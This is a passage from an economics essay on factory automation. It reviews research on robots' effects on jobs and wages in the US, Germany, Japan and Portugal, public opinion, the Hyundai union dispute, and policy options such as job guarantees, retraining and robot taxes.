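At $5.70 a valve, the machine costs only slightly less than the workers it replaces. Nine jobs disappear, and customers save about $30,000 a year, enough to pay for half a job elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. At $1 a valve, the machine displaces just as much labour, but the plant sells so many more valves that it needs five extra people. Employment stays the same if the machine costs about $2.55 a valve, less than half the cost of the labour.

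Each of the three machines raises output per worker by 11%. A rise in output per worker therefore doesn't show whether automation has saved much money or left much to share with the remaining workers.

New tasks can also restore demand for labour. If the plant in the second row started making custom valves and needed nine people to design and test them, it would again have 100 workers. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call this the reinstatement effect. They attribute the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

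### Fewer jobs in American towns

The best-known estimate of job losses comes from *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), which compares 722 American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, when the country added about one robot per thousand workers.

Nobody counts robots town by town, so the researchers predicted the number in each area from its industries in 1970 and the spread of robots in five European countries, using the same shift-share method as Chopra and Mukherji.

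One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%, compared with areas that gained no robots. About six jobs were lost for each robot added. Many of these jobs were outside factories, because people who lost work or pay spent less in local shops and on building work.

The national loss is smaller, since people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods and share in the profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate it at 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs in total, with wages 0.42% lower. This estimate is less certain than the local one because it depends on a model of trade between areas. The model assumes that a robot does the work of three people and cuts the cost of a task by 30%, as in the third row of the table.

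Assemblers, welders, machinists and people who move materials lost the most work. Men lost more than women, and even people with a master's degree or doctorate didn't gain. Rising imports from China reduced employment about two and a half times as much as robots did.

The areas more exposed to robots had not been doing worse before 1990, and the results hold when the car industry or Detroit is excluded. Other machinery and computers had no similar effect on jobs, which supports the idea that displacement caused the losses. However, the robot statistics had no breakdown by American industry before 2004, so the researchers scaled up figures for 2004 to 2007 to cover the whole period.

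The estimates also depend on the period studied. With data through 2014, the local effect on employment is about 40% smaller and the effect on wages about 40% larger. The researchers suggest that employers may have rehired some workers as pay fell.

### German factories hired fewer young people

Germany had far more robots than the United States, but *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found almost no effect on total employment there. It compared 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014 using a similar method. Each robot displaced 1.7 to 2 factory jobs, and services gained about as many.

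Few factory workers lost their jobs directly to robots. Workers in regions with more robots were more likely to stay at their original plant, and three-quarters of this effect came from workers who changed occupations within the plant. Their new occupations usually paid better and involved less routine work.

Factories adjusted mainly by hiring fewer newcomers. People who had not yet started work in 1994 accounted for just over half of the fall in factory employment. Young people in these regions went to university more often and took fewer apprenticeships, and many found jobs in services. This is a fairly gentle way to automate in an ageing country, where factories can let their workforce shrink as people retire, but it could leave them short of young technicians later.

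Average earnings hardly changed among people who had worked in factories in 1994, but those who stayed at their plant gained, while those who had to leave lost a lot and didn't easily recover. *Adjusting to Robots*, a 2018 presentation of the research by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, reported that robots raised output per worker but reduced wages and the labour share. The published study, however, found no clear effect on average regional wages.

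The estimate of German job losses was also uncertain. Regions with similar industries tend to experience similar economic shocks, and after allowing for this, Dauth and colleagues could not rule out that robots displaced no factory jobs, or that services gained none.

There are two further reasons for caution about the growth in services. Most of it was in business services, such as computing, cleaning and security, and some of these jobs may have moved from a factory's payroll to a contractor's. Nearly 30% of the growth came from people who had worked in other regions in 1994, and a region can gain workers this way without any increase in national employment.

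### Cheaper robots and more jobs in Japan

The most favourable results come from Japan. In *Robots and Employment*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) used robot prices to estimate the effect of robots between 1978 and 2017. Welding robots became much cheaper, while assembly robots fell less in price. Carmakers used many welding robots and electronics firms used mostly assembly robots, so the cost of automation fell faster for carmakers.

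When robots became 1% cheaper for an industry, it bought 1.54% more of them and employed 0.44% more people. The employment gains were similar for men and women, for young and old, and for workers with and without degrees. Across local areas, the researchers found that one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 2.2%. They calculated that the equivalent American figure was a fall of 1.6%.

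Lower costs seem to explain the growth. A 1% fall in robot prices was associated with a fall of about 0.26% in the price of an industry's products, excluding electrical machinery, whose price data were unreliable. The extra sales were in Japan, not abroad, so the result doesn't depend on Japan's success as an exporter.

The comparison covers only 13 industries, and Japanese carmakers might have grown for other reasons while welding robots became cheaper. But the result held when Adachi and colleagues left out the car and electrical industries, which bought the most robots. A comparison between industries also can't show how many jobs the whole country gained, since a growing industry may take workers from others.

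By contrast, *Robotics technology and firm-level employment adjustment in Japan* found that overall employment grew more slowly in manufacturing firms whose industry added robots. The study examined employment in each firm's separate divisions. Firms created more jobs in some divisions and cut more in others, and the increase in cuts was larger than the increase in new jobs.

### Higher productivity across countries

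In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, or roughly 5% over the period. Robots also lowered prices and had no clear effect on total employment, but low-skilled workers did a smaller share of the work.

Dauth and colleagues point out that such a result can hide large losses in factories and equally large gains elsewhere. Comparing whole industries also can't show what happened to the shops and builders around a factory, where many of the American losses occurred. The findings of *Robots at Work* and *Robots and Jobs* are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear.

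### Why a firm can grow while its industry shrinks

Companies that buy robots often take on more people. ITIF's *Spanish manufacturing firms increased their overall employment by 10 percent* (2019) describes a study by Michael Koch and co-authors that found this increase within four years of firms adopting robots. ITIF concludes that automation is not a general threat to workers, but the figure does not cover what happened to the firms' competitors.

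Suppose ten identical valve plants employ 1,000 people in total, and one of them buys the $1 machine. It sells 16,600 more valves and hires five people. But the average price of a valve falls by only 0.5%, so customers might buy 5,000 more valves in total. The plant takes the remaining 11,600 sales from the other nine, which then need about 12 fewer workers. The industry loses about seven jobs, even though the plant that automated has grown.

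If all ten plants buy the machine, none gains an advantage. The price falls by 5%, total sales rise by about 5%, and the industry employs 947 people instead of 1,000.

With reshoring, the plants that lose sales may be in another country. If all nine other plants were abroad, the home country would gain five jobs and lose none. An American manufacturer that competes mostly with imports could therefore create jobs at home by automating, while one that competes mostly with other American firms might reduce employment overall.

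Tiedtke (2025), in *Automation, Firm size and Skill Groups*, followed Portuguese firms from 2004 to 2021 to study which firms grow. Portugal makes almost no automation equipment, so a sudden jump in a firm's imports of robots, computer-controlled machines and similar equipment is a good sign that it has automated. Tiedtke compared firms that had just automated with firms that would automate later, because firms that never automate may be very different from those that do.

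Small firms added jobs after automating, while large firms, which employ most of the workers, cut them. The average firm grew, but Tiedtke weighted each firm by the hours its staff had worked and found that total hours fell by 17%.

The average firm can grow even when total employment falls. If nine firms with 10 workers each grow by 20% and one firm with 500 workers shrinks by 17%, the average firm grows by about 16%. But the small firms together gain 18 jobs while the large one loses 85, a net loss of 67.

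A small firm can double its sales without much affecting the market, while a large one may already supply most available customers. This might explain the pattern, but the timing of purchases could also matter. A small workshop may buy a machine because it has just won a big order, and a large company may buy one as part of a plan to cut staff.

Tiedtke also found that manual workers with little education did better than engineers and other technical specialists, in both small and large firms. This conflicts with the American and German evidence that robots mainly displace routine factory work. Modern equipment may be easier to operate, which would let firms use it with less-skilled staff.

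### Do robots do less harm where workers are scarce?

Workers in South Korea, Japan and Germany have fared better than Americans even though their factories use more robots. In 2014 there were 19.7 robots per thousand industrial workers in South Korea, 17.1 in Germany, 13.8 in Japan and 8.4 in the United States, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo. Dizikes reports that Acemoglu offers labour scarcity as "a potential explanation". On this account, firms in ageing countries were using robots to fill jobs for which they could not find workers, while American firms were more often replacing workers they already had.

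A robot that fills a vacancy puts nobody out of work at that plant. Workers can still miss out on higher pay, because the plant no longer needs to raise wages as much to fill its posts.

The gains in Japanese employment seem to come mainly from the later part of the period, when the workforce was ageing fastest. The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots in the service sector* (2021) reports that Japanese nursing homes, which struggle to find staff, took on more people after buying robots. But all the extra staff were in non-regular jobs, such as part-time or temporary posts. ITIF (2021) reports that Adachi and co-authors linked their result to strong demand for robots after Japan's post-war labour shortage.

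In the American Midwest, a strong economy seems to have offset the damage from robots. Research published by The Century Foundation, a think tank, found that the share of young, less-educated people in work rose from about 34% to 45.5% during the recovery that began in 2009. It estimated that with the same robots but no recovery, the share would have fallen to about 30%. This supports the view that displaced workers do better when other employers are hiring.

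Germany fits Acemoglu's argument less well. Its population was ageing, but unemployment was high for much of the period that Dauth and colleagues studied and exceeded 10% in 2005. German factories weren't generally short of applicants when they bought many of their robots.

Unions may explain more of the German result. In regions where union membership was above the median, robots displaced about a third as many factory jobs as in other regions, and plants kept more of their staff. These estimates are imprecise, and the two groups of regions may differ in other ways. But German works councils, which are elected to represent a plant's staff, can negotiate alternatives to mass layoffs, and most American workers have no equivalent.

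Comparing four countries can't separate the effect of labour scarcity from the effects of unions, exports, training and the mix of industries. A better test would compare areas within one country that gained similar numbers of robots but had different vacancy and unemployment rates. Until someone does this, the claim is plausible but unproven, and employers' complaints of a shortage aren't enough to show that their robots will be harmless.

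### Weak productivity in American factories

Vance's promise of higher wages depends on rising output per worker. According to official statistics, output per hour in American factories roughly doubled between 1987 and 2010 but hardly grew over the next 15 years or so. The number of robots roughly doubled in that later period.

Robots may still raise productivity, but there were too few of them to have much effect on the total. If 200,000 extra robots each did the work of three people, together they did the work of 600,000, about 5% of the factory workforce. Over 14 years, that would add less than 0.4% a year to output per worker. Growth before 2010 had averaged about 3% a year, so most of the slowdown must have another cause.

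Part of the slowdown in manufacturing productivity may be a matter of measurement. When a computer chip becomes twice as fast at the same price, statisticians count this as more output. Such improvements added a lot to measured productivity in the 1990s and less after 2010. *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (2025), by Enghin Atalay and co-authors, found that a few computer-related industries accounted for nearly all of the slowdown, and that official figures miss some improvements in quality. Factories may therefore have done better than the official figures show.

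If productivity really has been flat, however, firms have little extra output to fund higher wages. Workers received 46% of the value produced in US manufacturing in 2016. Raising their pay by 20% without producing more per hour would increase that share to about 55%. The extra pay would come out of profits and the money available for new machines, unless firms could raise their prices.

More robots would help, but the gain would be smaller than the rise in output per worker suggests. Tripling the number in American factories, as Atkinson wants, would add about 787,000. If each did the work of three people, they would replace 2.4 million workers, and output per remaining worker would rise by about 23% if total output stayed the same. If the robots cost 30% less than the workers they replaced, who each cost $65,000 a year, firms would save $46 billion a year. If the remaining workers received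 the entire saving, about $4,400 each, the cost of employing them would rise by about 7%.

Workers might receive none of the gains from robots. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, one more robot per thousand workers raises productivity by 0.33% in the industries that trade with other areas and raises income from capital by 1.87%, but wages fall. One reason is a shortage of integrators, who install robots in factories. When demand for robots rises, integrators can charge more, so they and the robot makers keep some of the gains that would otherwise lead to lower prices and more jobs. Training more integrators would therefore help factory workers as well as factory owners.

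### Older robots and AI-controlled ones

Nearly all of this evidence concerns robots that repeat fixed movements. The main American and German data end by 2014, and the Japanese data end in 2017. In the years Acemoglu and Restrepo studied, the car industry had 38% of the robots. AI-controlled robots may spread to wiring, sewing and packing, which employ different people in different places. They might therefore affect areas that earlier robots did not, because the factories there made clothes or many small batches.

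Forecasts based on the older estimates have proved wrong. In 2015 the Boston Consulting Group published a scenario in which the world's stock of robots would quadruple by 2025. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that this would add 5.25 robots per thousand American workers and reduce the share of people in work by a percentage point. The world's stock did more than triple, but most of the growth was in China. In 2024 the United States had a total of only about 2.5 robots per thousand workers.

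The savings from AI-controlled robots are also uncertain. A robot that solders cables almost as fast as a skilled worker is still "so-so" automation if it costs nearly as much as the worker. Early humanoids, which are slower than people, could easily be "so-so" too. But if AI cuts the cost of programming and installation, integrators would be less of a bottleneck, and robots could save much more money than older ones did. Employment could then grow in industries where lower prices bring in many new customers.

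The new jobs may also be harder to find. In Germany, business services took on many of the young people whom factories no longer hired, but AI software can now do some of that work too. Studies show that AI software can raise output, but workers may not share the gains. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites a study of a single firm where customer-support staff resolved 15% more problems an hour with AI. The employer could use such a gain to raise pay, serve more customers or cut staff. Marciniak also cites evidence that American firms investing heavily in AI grew faster in both sales and employment, with the gains concentrated among larger firms. In Portugal, automation equipment benefited smaller firms more, so which firms gain may depend on the technology.

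## Will workers and voters accept factory automation?

People object to factory automation for three main reasons. Some fear losing their jobs. Others expect to keep their jobs but think the owners will take most of the gains. Still others object to losing control over their work, for instance when a machine sets the pace or management brings in robots without asking them. Each objection needs a different remedy. A promise of no layoffs, for example, doesn't address a worker's complaint about bonuses.

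### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans think the country would be better off if more people worked in manufacturing. In YouGov's December 2025 poll of 1,100 adult citizens, *Industry Jobs*, 60% said so, while 27% expected no difference and 5% said the country would be worse off. Health care ranked highest of the 22 industries in the poll, at 71%. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that more manufacturing workers would make the country better off, according to YouGov's article on the results.

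A 2024 Cato survey of about 2,000 people found higher support, at 80%. The gap doesn't show that support has fallen, because YouGov offered "no difference" as an answer and more than a quarter of people chose it.

Far fewer people want a factory job themselves. In the survey reported in Cato Institute's *Americans think manufacturing employment great*, 25% of respondents thought they would be better off in a factory than in their current work, rising to 36% among people aged 18 to 29. But factories employ only about 8% of American workers, so 25% would be far more people than they could take on. AEI's *Is there really pent up demand for ten times the manufacturing jobs* warns against misreading the figure. Agreeing with a survey statement is also very different from applying for a job at $22 an hour.

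Both polls were about jobs, not output. A reshored plant that needs a fifth of the usual workers would create few of the jobs these voters say they want. They might like its products more if automation lowered their prices. In EIG's *2025 American Worker Survey Topline* (2025), 41% of respondents picked cutting the cost of everyday essentials as the first thing politicians should do to make life better for American workers.

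Recent polls about technology at work have mostly asked about AI in general. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 employed Americans in October 2024, 52% were worried about the future use of AI in the workplace, but only 32% expected it to reduce their own job opportunities in the long run. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Many people therefore seem to worry more about others' jobs than their own.

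Europeans were more positive in a Eurobarometer survey of about 26,000 people, which the European Commission published in 2025. More than 60% had a favourable view of robots and AI at work, but 84% thought the technology needed careful management to protect workers' privacy and keep its use transparent.

### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

English farm labourers rioted about 3,000 times between the summers of 1830 and 1832. They burned farmhouses, smashed threshing machines and sent farmers threatening letters signed by the mythical "Captain Swing", according to Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019). Threshing, which separates grain from the stalk, had given labourers much of their winter work.

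*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) used old advertisements and farm surveys to trace where threshing machines had spread, and found more riots in those places. Farmers in troubled areas might have had other reasons to buy machines, so the study also used the share of heavy soil in each parish to predict where farmers would buy them. Heavy soil suits wheat, the crop that early machines threshed best, and riots can't change the soil. This method also suggested that the machines were an important cause of the riots. The result would be misleading if wheat-growing parishes were more prone to riots for some other reason, such as long spells without work in winter.

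The machines caused less rioting where labourers could find other jobs, and more where enclosure, the fencing-off of common land, had already made them poor. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire and said the question is why the forest was dry, since someone will always throw a match.

Labour shortages may have helped create the conditions for unrest over machines. As described earlier, Voth and other colleagues found that areas that sent many men to fight Napoleon adopted more labour-saving machines. When the war ended in 1815, the men came home and the machines were still there. A government that encourages automation during a shortage might face the same problem if the shortage ends in a recession.

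An earlier working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and the number of new patents grew more slowly for decades in areas that had riots. This claim is less well supported than the link between machines and riots, because the published summary leaves it out.

### Hyundai's humanoid robots

The best-known current dispute is at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker. Hyundai plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028 and later at other factories. In January 2026, Hyundai's Korean union told members that "not a single robot" using new technology would enter the workplace without an agreement, according to *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (Reuters, 2026).

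Hyundai Motor's union predicted that humanoid robots would cause a "huge employment shock", accused the company of using them to maximise profit, and demanded a veto over their deployment, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026). It also complained that Hyundai planned to raise the Georgia plant's capacity from under 100,000 cars a year to more than 500,000 by 2028. Workers in Ulsan, where Hyundai has its main Korean plant, can see this American reshoring as offshoring.

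HR Katha's *Focus to be on long-term interests of staff & company* (2026) reports that upkeep for a robot like Atlas might cost up to $9,500 a year, far less than a worker. That excludes the robot's price, which analysts put at about $130,000. They think the robot could pay for itself within two years. To recover both costs in that time, each robot would have to save about $75,000 a year in labour, which may be hard for a machine that works more slowly than a person.

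Hyundai says the robots will mainly do repetitive and dangerous tasks that people avoid. Roboticists often justify their work this way, but they rarely say which jobs they mean. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 919 robotics publications that used the phrase. Only 2.7% defined any of the three words, and 8.7% named a specific job. The researchers, who work at an institute that Hyundai has funded, recommend asking the workers themselves, because official records can miss as many as 70% of injuries and an engineer may not notice that workers value their autonomy and their relationships with colleagues.

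In June 2026, more than 86% of the Hyundai Motor union's roughly 40,000 members voted to strike (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) gives the figure as 92%, which is probably the share of votes cast. Partial strikes began in July, and in August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. Hyundai lost production of about 55,200 cars and at least 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion) in sales because of the strikes.

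The two sides reached a deal on 25 August. The table compares the union's main demands with the reported terms.

| Objection | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Losing jobs | Guaranteed employment as AI and robots arrive | 500 new technical workers by the end of 2028 |
| Sharing the gains | A bonus of 30% of net profit, or about 76 million won per member | A pay package worth about 41 million won ($29,500) per member |
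| Losing control | No robots without the union's agreement | Information about new technology and a joint response to changes |

Hyundai Motor union members approved the wage deal on 31 August, with 61.55% of the 31,166 voters in favour, according to 헤럴드경제's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026). Hyundai agreed to raise the retirement age if the law changes. Yonhap's *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) reports that the company said the union had accepted that robotics and AI were essential to its survival.

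The Hyundai union seems to have won little on robots. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) describes the deal as trading the pace of automation for job security, but the reported terms neither limit that pace nor guarantee anyone's job. The 500 recruits may not even replace the workers who retire, since more than 1,100 would retire every year if union members were spread evenly over a 35-year career.

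People disagree about whether this strike was over robots. A press report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026) called it the first strike in the car industry to stop a plant over humanoids. Hyundai told HR Katha that this was inaccurate and that robots in Korean plants were not part of the talks. 헤럴드경제 also leaves robots out of its list of the main sticking points, which includes pay, bonuses and the retirement age. But Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, calls new technology one of the key issues, and the union had formally demanded AI-related job guarantees. Robots were probably a real grievance, but union members settled mainly in return for money.

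Hyundai went ahead with its plans. By September its Georgia centre for training Atlas robots was in full operation, and the company still expected to use about 25,000 of the robots worldwide, according to *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026). A proposal to bring the robots to Ulsan would be a harder test of the union's demand for a veto.

Hyundai's sister company Kia reached its own tentative deal without a strike. The deal included a separate accord on job security, according to iNews24's *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의* (2026). Both sides promised to respond jointly to industrial change and to try to turn greater competitiveness into secure jobs, but the accord does not guarantee them.

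### Other carmakers and the American docks

The United Auto Workers' 2023 contracts with General Motors, Ford and Stellantis raised basic pay by 25% over four and a half years and gave members the right to strike over plant closures. The union also asked for a 32-hour week at 40 hours' pay, but didn't get it. The contracts expire in April 2028, so the next negotiations will happen when carmakers may be ready to buy humanoid robots in large numbers.

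In December 2024, Volkswagen's German workers agreed to give up some pay in return for a promise of no compulsory layoffs before the end of 2030. The company still planned to cut more than 35,000 jobs through retirement and voluntary departures. Weak demand and high costs were the main reasons for these cuts, but a company introducing robots could make the same kind of deal.

American dockworkers won much stricter limits on machines. About 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association struck for three days at Atlantic and Gulf coast ports in October 2024. They went back after employers offered a pay rise of about 62% over six years, and the two sides settled the automation dispute in January 2025. The contract, which runs until September 2030, bans fully automated equipment. Ports can add partly automated cranes, but only with agreed staffing. According to press reports,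 employers must add at least one worker for each new crane.

As president-elect in December 2024, Donald Trump backed the dockworkers, saying the money saved by automation was nowhere near worth the harm to workers. His position is hard to reconcile with Vance's enthusiasm for machines that replace cheap labour.

Factory workers would struggle to win such terms. Most cargo for the eastern United States has no practical alternative to the ports there, so port employers can pass the cost of extra staff on to importers and exporters. A factory that keeps an unnecessary worker beside every robot may lose its customers to a foreign plant that doesn't.

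### Robots and votes

Few voters can bargain over automation, but they can punish politicians for it at elections. *Political Machinery* (2018), by Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen, used a shift-share design to estimate each US local labour market's exposure to robots, and compared this with the change in the Republican share of the presidential vote from 2012 to 2016. Trump's gains were larger in more exposed areas, even after controlling for Chinese imports.

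A study of the 2016 US presidential election calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years before the vote. Trump won each of these states by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect could have changed the result, as could many other influences. The study used data on areas, which can't show whether the people who lost work to robots were the ones who changed their votes.

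*Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (2021), by Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig, used surveys of individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Measuring vulnerability by how easily a robot could do each person's current job would miss people whom robots had already displaced, such as a welder who lost his job to a robot and now works in a shop.

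The researchers therefore used each person's characteristics, such as age and education, to predict what job they would have had before robots spread. Suppose someone had a 20% chance of a job with an automation score of 0.9 and an 80% chance of one with a score of 0.2. Their overall score would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. The researchers then multiplied each person's score by the pace of robot adoption in their country. People with higher scores were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after the researchers accounted for attitudes to immigration and the effects of globalisation.

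These parties campaign mainly on immigration and national identity, not robots. In *Misattributed Blame?* (2022), the political scientist Nicole Wu found in a large survey from the 2016 election that American workers in jobs at greater risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade and want less immigration. She argues that they blame foreigners for harm caused by automation.

Voters who blame trade for lost factory jobs may be partly right. Factory jobs that robots can do are often easy to move abroad too, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found that Chinese imports eliminated more American jobs than robots did. *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (2020), by Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik, separates the two causes with an experiment. Americans read an invented news story about layoffs at a factory, and the researchers varied the stated cause. Support for limits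 on imports rose even among people who read that new technology was responsible.

People who lose their jobs to machines could end up encouraging more automation if they respond by voting for tariffs and less immigration. Those policies make labour scarcer and give domestic factories more reason to buy machines. There is some evidence for each step, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

### Is resistance weaker where workers are scarce?

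A national shortage of workers doesn't prevent resistance to automation. Workers have resisted it in South Korea, which has one of the world's fastest-ageing populations, and American dockworkers went on strike when unemployment was only about 4%. Still, the English riots suggest that people resist machines less when other jobs are available.

The quality of the next job helps explain why. Suppose two workers each have a 20% chance of losing their job to a machine:

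| | Assembler | Dockworker or carworker |
|---|---|---|
| Current pay | $46,000 | $90,000 |
| Pay in the next job | $44,000 | $50,000 |
| Time without work | 1 month | 3 months |
| Loss over ten years if displaced | about $24,000 | about $410,000 |
| Expected loss | about $5,000 | about $80,000 |

During a labour shortage, workers who lose their jobs find new ones sooner and at better pay than they otherwise would, but highly paid carworkers usually still can't find another job as good. Hyundai's workers therefore have a lot to lose from automation, even though small Korean factories need people. Resistance should be weakest in the low-paid jobs that employers find hardest to fill, because robots there often fill vacancies.

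Labour shortages can also make resistance to automation more effective, because employers find it harder to replace strikers when few people are looking for work. Workers may therefore get more in return for accepting a machine, even if they object to it less.

Workers' prospects after a layoff may affect acceptance of automation as much as the number of vacancies does. In a 2017 European survey, 80% of Swedes had a positive view of robots and AI, compared with about 61% across the European Union. Swedish unemployment was then nearly 7%, so a labour shortage is unlikely to explain the difference. Swedish employers and unions jointly fund councils that help laid-off workers find jobs, and most of these workers are back in work within a year. The councils may not be the full explanation, because Swedes also trust their institutions more than most Europeans do.

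### Guarantees, notice and retraining

A no-layoff guarantee directly addresses workers' fear of losing their jobs, because the firm has to cut its workforce through retirements and resignations instead. If 4% of a plant's 1,000 workers leave each year and the plant doesn't replace them, it will have about 815 after five years. The guarantee costs the firm little if machines take over work no faster than workers leave, so it suits an ageing workforce. German factories adjusted to robots mainly in this way, which suggests that it can work. Part of the burden falls on young people who would have liked those jobs and have no vote in the union.

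Job guarantees become expensive when sales fall. From 1984, American carmakers paid most of the wages of workers displaced by new technology, under a scheme called the jobs bank. By 2005 about 12,000 people were in it. The workers' union gave it up in 2009, when General Motors and Chrysler were going bankrupt.

Advance notice is cheaper. US law already requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of plant closures and mass layoffs. *Mandatory Advance Notice of Layoff*, by Jonas Cederlöf and co-authors, found that Swedish workers entitled to longer notice spent less time out of work and earned more in their next job. Some of them worked less hard once they knew, which is a cost to the firm. American unions also want notice before new machines are installed, which would let workers negotiate over how the firm uses them. Hyundai's promise to share information is a mild form of such notice.

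Retraining has a mixed record. A large randomised study of US federal programmes found that offering people money for training did little to raise their earnings over the next two and a half years. Programmes that train carefully chosen applicants for particular industries, often with employers' help, have done much better. Four trials reviewed by Lawrence Katz and co-authors in 2022 found earnings gains of 14 to 39% in the year after training. But most of the trainees were low-paid workers, so the results may not apply to 55-year-old machine operators.

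The closest evidence on displaced factory workers comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid to retrain Americans who had lost their jobs to imports. Benjamin Hyman compared similar applicants whose cases had gone to strict or lenient officials. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. Workers who lost their jobs to machines alone didn't qualify, and Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. If a country wants both more automation and enough maintenance technicians, retraining operators is still an obvious thing to try, particularly if the plant has a specific job waiting for them.

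### Profit shares and shorter hours

A profit share answers the complaint that owners take all the gains, and it gives workers a reason to want automation to succeed. But it pays only those who keep their jobs, and its size depends on much more than automation. For 2024, General Motors paid its American factory workers up to $14,500 each, while Stellantis paid up to $3,780.

Workers also care about the form of payment. The Korean site Newsway reported in August 2026 that workers at the chipmaker SK hynix had rejected a pay deal by 25 votes. Many objected to taking 60% of their profit share in company stock. A worker who holds the employer's shares could lose both savings and a job if the company fails.

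Shorter hours spread the remaining work over more people. If a machine raises output per hour by 10%, a plant can cut the week from 40 hours to about 36.4 and produce as much as before with the same staff. If the plant also keeps weekly pay the same, the workers get the whole gain as free time, and nothing is left to pay for the machine.

Past cuts in hours have done little to create jobs. Jennifer Hunt found that when German unions negotiated a shorter week in the 1980s and 1990s, hourly pay rose and employment didn't clearly increase. When France cut its standard week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz found that workers who had been working 40 hours became more likely to lose their jobs. Shorter hours also make a labour shortage worse, though a plant might still offer them to attract recruits.

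### Taxing robots

A robot tax would slow the displacement of workers by making machines more expensive, and it would raise money to help those displaced. Bill Gates proposed one in 2017. That same year, South Korea reduced a tax break for automation equipment. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, although it imposed no new tax.

The main objection is that the tax leads firms to use more expensive production methods than necessary. Suppose a $250,000 robot costs $57,300 a year, as in the earlier example, and does work that would cost $60,000 by hand. A 10% tax on the robot's price adds about $3,700 a year, so the firm keeps the worker. If that worker could soon have found an equally productive job elsewhere, the country loses $2,700 a year. In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should never distort production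 in this way. It can let firms choose the cheapest method and use taxes on income or spending to help those who lose out.

One of those conditions is that the government can tax different kinds of income and spending as it likes. In practice, an income tax can't easily distinguish a displaced welder from a shop assistant who earns the same. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, uses a model in which today's routine workers can no longer change occupations, though young people can still choose theirs. In this model, taxing robots supports the routine workers' pay, and the best tax is above zero until they retire and zero afterwards.

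The justified tax on robots may be small. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning used a more general model and evidence on how robots affect American wages to calculate a tax of between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. Congress instead lowered the cost of automation by a similar amount in 2025. A tax of about 2.5% on the $250,000 installation would cancel what a corporation gains from that year's tax law.

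A small tax on robots would stop firms from buying only those that barely save money, the "so-so" robots that add least to output. The tax would also need a workable definition of a robot. If it covered robot arms but not fixed machines or software, firms would buy more of the untaxed equipment instead.

A robot tax works against reshoring because it raises costs in domestic factories but not in foreign ones. In the earlier pump example, the automated home plant beat imports by $2 a pump with the help of a 20% tariff. It spent $18 a pump on machinery, so a 10% tax on that spending would take away $1.80 of its advantage. Taxing profits instead, or paying for retraining out of general revenue, would put less of the burden on the plants the government is trying to attract.
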